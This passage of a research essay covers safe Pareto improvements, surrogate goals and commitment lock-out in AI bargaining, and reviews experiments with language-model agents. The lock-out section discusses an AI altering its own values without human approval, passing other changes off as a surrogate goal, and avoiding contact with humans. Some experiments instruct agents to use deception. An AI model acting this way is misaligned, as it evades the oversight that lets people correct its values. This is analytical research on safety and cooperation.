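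However, the folk theorem for conditional disclosure doesn't show that players would choose to disclose. It describes equilibria in which players start from the same probabilities and correctly predict each other's devices. The PMM guarantee is meant for players whose beliefs may be wrong, so an extension would have to show that such players don't expect to lose by offering to disclose. This is doubtful if the other side can use the information to bargain harder. If Bobbesia's program reveals that Bobbesia's army is weak, Aliceland's program might use this to find a better fallback, but it might also raise its demand. Bobbesia would want a commitment that Aliceland's demand will stay the same. The proof would also have to deal with Finnveden's objection, which applies even without private information.

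Even a successful extension wouldn't prevent the war between Aliceland and a strong Bobbesia. The PMM is (0, 0), as in the Costly War game, and both countries already expect more than 0 from fighting. The guarantee would help only if war were worse for at least one of them than giving up the whole territory.

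## Do AI agents use such commitments, and could early choices rule them out?

The guarantees in earlier sections apply to agents that can bind themselves and read each other's programs accurately. Researchers have started to test AI systems that can do some of this, mostly in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. The tests give fairly good evidence that AI agents can use commitments to cooperate, but very little evidence about whether they could make a clash less harmful without changing their demands.

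### Reading another agent's program

A conditional commitment is useful only if the other side can tell what it does. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They also tested versions of the code with the comments removed and every name replaced by a meaningless string, so that the models couldn't guess the answer from a helpful label.

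The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, correctly judged 87.6 percent of the original programs and 84.2 percent of the scrambled ones, misjudging about 38 of the 239 scrambled programs. Two weaker models got fewer than half of the originals right when they answered immediately, but about 80 percent when they reasoned in writing first. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

These are good scores, but the test covers only how a strategy behaves against one very simple opponent. An agent considering a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) faces a harder question. Aliceland would want to know how Bobbesia's program responds to many different programs, and in particular whether it demands more from a country that accepts a fallback.

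### Writing programs for others to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program received the opponent's code and played ten rounds. The agents then saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each of ten runs. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

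The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one. All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

The researchers also simulated a population where the more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix of types.

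It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which uses only the other player's past moves. The agents still paid attention to their opponents' code between matches, since a language model judge classed only 9.9 percent of their later strategies as independent of the opponent's previous program.

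In Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, the model also reads the other agent's code before its own program runs. Two agents based on o4-mini took turns writing a program in response to the other's code, then revised it using error messages and the payoffs it earned. They quickly found the best outcome in three small coordination games, including one where that outcome gives each player 11 but each can lose 30 if their choices don't match. The results were much less stable in a grid game where two agents have to collect food together, and the researchers say the method needs more work.

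Both players in the three small games always receive the same payoff, so they have nothing to bargain over. The results also don't include a comparison with agents that can't see each other's code. An agent that writes its program after reading the other's moves second, which is harmless when the players want the same thing but a weakness when they don't. In the Scheduling Game, such an agent would read "always slot 1" and give way.

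In a newer test, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine strategies in ordinary language instead of code, for a game in which one player either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the dividing player's strategy required. Every strategy faced every other in both roles. A strategy that shares only with those who would share with it scored highest, and one that always takes everything scored lowest. When two copies of the winning strategy met, sharing and refusing to share were both consistent with it, and the model had them share.

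The second- and third-place strategies took everything from each other. One refuses to share with anyone who is generous to exploiters, and the other with anyone who would exploit the unconditionally generous. On Glass's payoff scale, with 60 units to divide, each got about 4.1 from the two encounters and would have got 6.9 if both had shared. Both strategies can cooperate, but their standards for who deserves it conflict, like the standards of fairness in earlier sections. Neither strategy included a fallback for such a conflict.

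### Agents that can bind themselves

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave reinforcement-learning agents an explicit commitment device. These agents learn by trial and error from their payoffs and are not language models. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all commit, the plan binds them. Otherwise, each acts independently.

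In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, but still defected without an agreement. They reached the highest possible total payoff of −2. Agents without a commitment device settled on mutual defection, as did agents that could offer each other payments, for a total of −4. Agents with a mediator that tried to maximise the total came second. The commitment device also worked best in a 16-step grid game. In a public goods game with up to ten players, where everyone gains if all contribute but each does better by holding back, agents accepted more than 99 percent of joint plans.

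Another of their games is closer to bargaining. The possible payoffs at each step are (0, 0), (2, −1) and (−1, 2), so no single step can benefit both players. When the agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per step. But taking turns is an obvious compromise in a symmetric game, and the experiment doesn't show what the agents would do if each insisted on a different compromise.

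One version of the method penalises proposals during training if they leave any agent worse off than acting independently would. The penalty favours Pareto improvements over independent action, but only on average and only for the way the agents currently play, so it is weaker than a safe Pareto improvement.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation between language models. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other. The models were told to maximise their own points. In some versions, they could hand their decision to a mediator, whose published plan depended on which other players had also done so. In others, they could sign a contract for payments that depended on their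 actions. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

The table shows how much of the gain from mutual cooperation the models achieved. The last column gives the result of a simulation in which the more successful models become more common:

| | Share of the gain, all models equally common | Share of the gain after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no help | 7% | 2% |
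| New partners, with their past actions visible | 32% | Not calculated |
| The same, with more history about earlier partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract with payments | 80% | 100% |

The margins of error overlap for repetition and mediation, and for mediation and contracts, but the difference between a single game and any of these three is large. The models mostly cited self-interest when explaining their choices, so the commitments seem to have made cooperation worthwhile for them without making them kinder.

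Contracts also changed how the gains were divided. Gemini 3 Flash, without written reasoning, earned 114 percent of what it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56 percent and GPT-4o 45 percent. Mutual cooperation gives the largest possible total in all four games, so a model can exceed 100 percent only if others fall short. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. A mechanism can therefore make cooperation more common and still leave some agents with a poor deal.

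### From cooperation to a safer clash

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can easily see what to agree on, but they need a way to trust each other. In the Costly War game, Aliceland and Bobbesia can keep all their promises and still fight, because those promises are incompatible. An agent could therefore score perfectly in the Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing what to do in the Costly War game.

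Agents can soften the second kind of failure without shifting bargaining power only if they accept a less harmful fallback and make the same demands they would have made without it. To test this, researchers could have pairs of agents divide the territory several times, with and without a fallback, and compare their demands. They could also tell some agents in advance that their counterpart will refuse the fallback, and let others find out too late to change their demands. An agent that raised its demand, as Bobbesia did, would fail the test even if it willingly accepted the fallback.

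None of the experiments above does this. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It measured whether models respond alike to two kinds of threat, but it fixed the threats in advance, so nobody could respond by demanding more.

### Two kinds of lock-out

Future agents might be better at using safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), but earlier decisions may prevent them from doing so. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni calls this lock-out and distinguishes losing the incentive to agree to an SPI from losing the means to implement one.

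With incentive lock-out, the agents could still carry out the SPI, but at least one no longer wants to. Suppose Aliceland offers a simulated war only to countries that would make the same demands without one. Bobbesia has already bound itself to demand 80 because it expected Aliceland to offer a simulated war. Both countries still have the technology for the simulation, but Aliceland won't agree to it because Bobbesia doesn't meet its condition. If their demands clash, they will fight a real war.

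With implementation lock-out, an agent may be unable to adopt an SPI even if it wants one and has a willing counterpart. An early AI could cause this by binding its successor to an unconditional demand and forbidding any renegotiation. Developers could also cause it with a rule they introduced for a good reason.

DiGiovanni's example is a ban on changing an AI's values without human approval, which developers impose to keep the AI from drifting away from the goals they gave it. Adopting a surrogate goal also changes the AI's values, so the ban covers it. In normal circumstances, the AI can explain why it wants to care about burnt money, and its overseers can approve. But if a war between AIs wipes out humanity, nobody is left to give approval. An AI that obeys the ban then can't adopt a surrogate goal, and other AIs will keep threatening what it originally valued.

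The developers could have added an exception for cases where the change is a surrogate goal and the AI can't consult humans. DiGiovanni thinks this would add very little risk of the AI acquiring bad values. That seems plausible if the AI can reliably tell when both conditions hold. But the exception would need careful wording, because an AI that wanted different values for other reasons could call them a surrogate goal, and it might have a motive to avoid contact with humans.

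A ban on changing values doesn't have to rule out every SPI. An agent can treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones without changing its other preferences, and a simulated war requires no new goal. Developers could permit both in advance and otherwise keep the ban. If they never considered the question, a cautious AI might interpret the ban broadly and avoid both.

### Why surrogate goals may have to come first

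Developers could also undermine a surrogate goal by adding it too late. As with Bobbesia's delegate, whoever decides how hard to bargain needs a stake in the redirected threats, and an agent has none until it adopts the goal.

Consider Bob again, whose business would lose $500 if Alice ran her advertisements. Suppose she demands $60 and is 20 percent likely to carry out her threat if refused. An agent that already cares about burnt money as much as about the advertisements would pay the $60, because refusing has an expected cost of 0.2 × $500 = $100.

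Now suppose Bob fixes the policy before he gives the agent its surrogate goal. Because he expects Alice to threaten to burn her own money, which would cost him nothing, he binds the agent to refuse every threat. But then Alice has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat. If the policy doesn't deter her and she threatens to run the advertisements, the agent has to refuse, and Bob expects to lose $100 instead of $60.

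DiGiovanni says only that surrogate goals "arguably" have to come before other bargaining commitments. The case for this order is stronger if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence, because they would then object to any demand Bob chose with the surrogate goal in mind.

For other SPIs, the best time to commit is less clear. The existing proofs assume that agents choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni reports that unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but that result still needs checking. If SPIs are harder to agree on once one side has moved, an agent that waits too long could lose the chance to agree on one.

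Hurry makes commitment races dangerous, but two agents can both adopt surrogate goals early without clashing, because a surrogate goal doesn't commit an agent to any particular demand. The danger of adopting one early is that an agent chooses a poor surrogate before it knows what threats it will face.

### Planned tests and early evidence

The agenda proposes evaluations of whether current models make choices that could rule out SPIs. Some would test behaviour, such as whether a model recommends an irreversible commitment because a user asks for one, or fails to suggest an SPI when it would clearly help. Others would test reasoning, for example whether a model can tell if a proposal is an SPI, whether it is overconfident about questions that experts dispute, and whether it looks for relevant information before making a high-stakes commitment.

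The researchers plan to begin with ordinary conversations, then have language-model agents negotiate through subagents, and eventually use more realistic environments such as Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy. They also want to test whether giving a model reading material about SPIs improves its choices. They would share the results with safety teams at AI companies.

These are plans, and the agenda offers only a preliminary example and an informal impression of current models. DiGiovanni writes that these models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of context. A separate benchmark would measure which parts of SPI research models can do. The researchers intend to keep this benchmark for their own use, partly because training on it could improve models' conceptual reasoning in general.

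Any results from these evaluations may be hard to apply. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and is unsure how well findings about today's models will apply to later ones. A model may also have a good reason to refuse an SPI, such as uncertainty about whether the other side will raise its demands, so the evaluations need to distinguish sound caution from confused reasoning. Attempts to fix a failure could also backfire, for instance by making an AI so wary of commitments that it puts off the ones an SPI requires.

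### Would capable agents adopt SPIs anyway?

AIs powerful enough to fight catastrophic wars may also be clever enough to discover SPIs, and DiGiovanni thinks they will probably use SPIs by default, but isn't confident enough to rely on this. AIs or people could rule out SPIs by mistake first, and AIs that improve in other abilities may not learn to reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. Agents could also discover SPIs too late, after a conflict has begun.

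The lock-out point is the strongest part of this reply, because intelligence doesn't help an agent escape a commitment that really binds it. How much the point matters depends on how likely early developers and AIs are to make such commitments. The agenda describes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

One reader of the agenda argued that smart agents don't need SPIs, because they can refuse unfair demands often enough to make those demands unprofitable. DiGiovanni replied that someone who expected a softer policy from them may already have committed to a threat.

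Kovařík, who devised the caravan example, asked for a list of scenarios in which SPIs should help if researchers had already solved most of the problems on the agenda. He has thought about SPIs a great deal but has always prioritized other research because he couldn't find good enough ways to make progress on them. He hoped concrete cases would provide better intuitions and make progress easier.

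DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios matter but asked Kovařík for an example. The agenda already includes a plan to collect situations in which SPIs could become impossible, which might lead to a short checklist for developers and AIs. Kovařík's list would instead start with cases where an SPI succeeds. For each case, one could ask who makes the commitments, how the other side checks them, and what would have happened otherwise. The answers would also help developers judge which options are worth keeping open.
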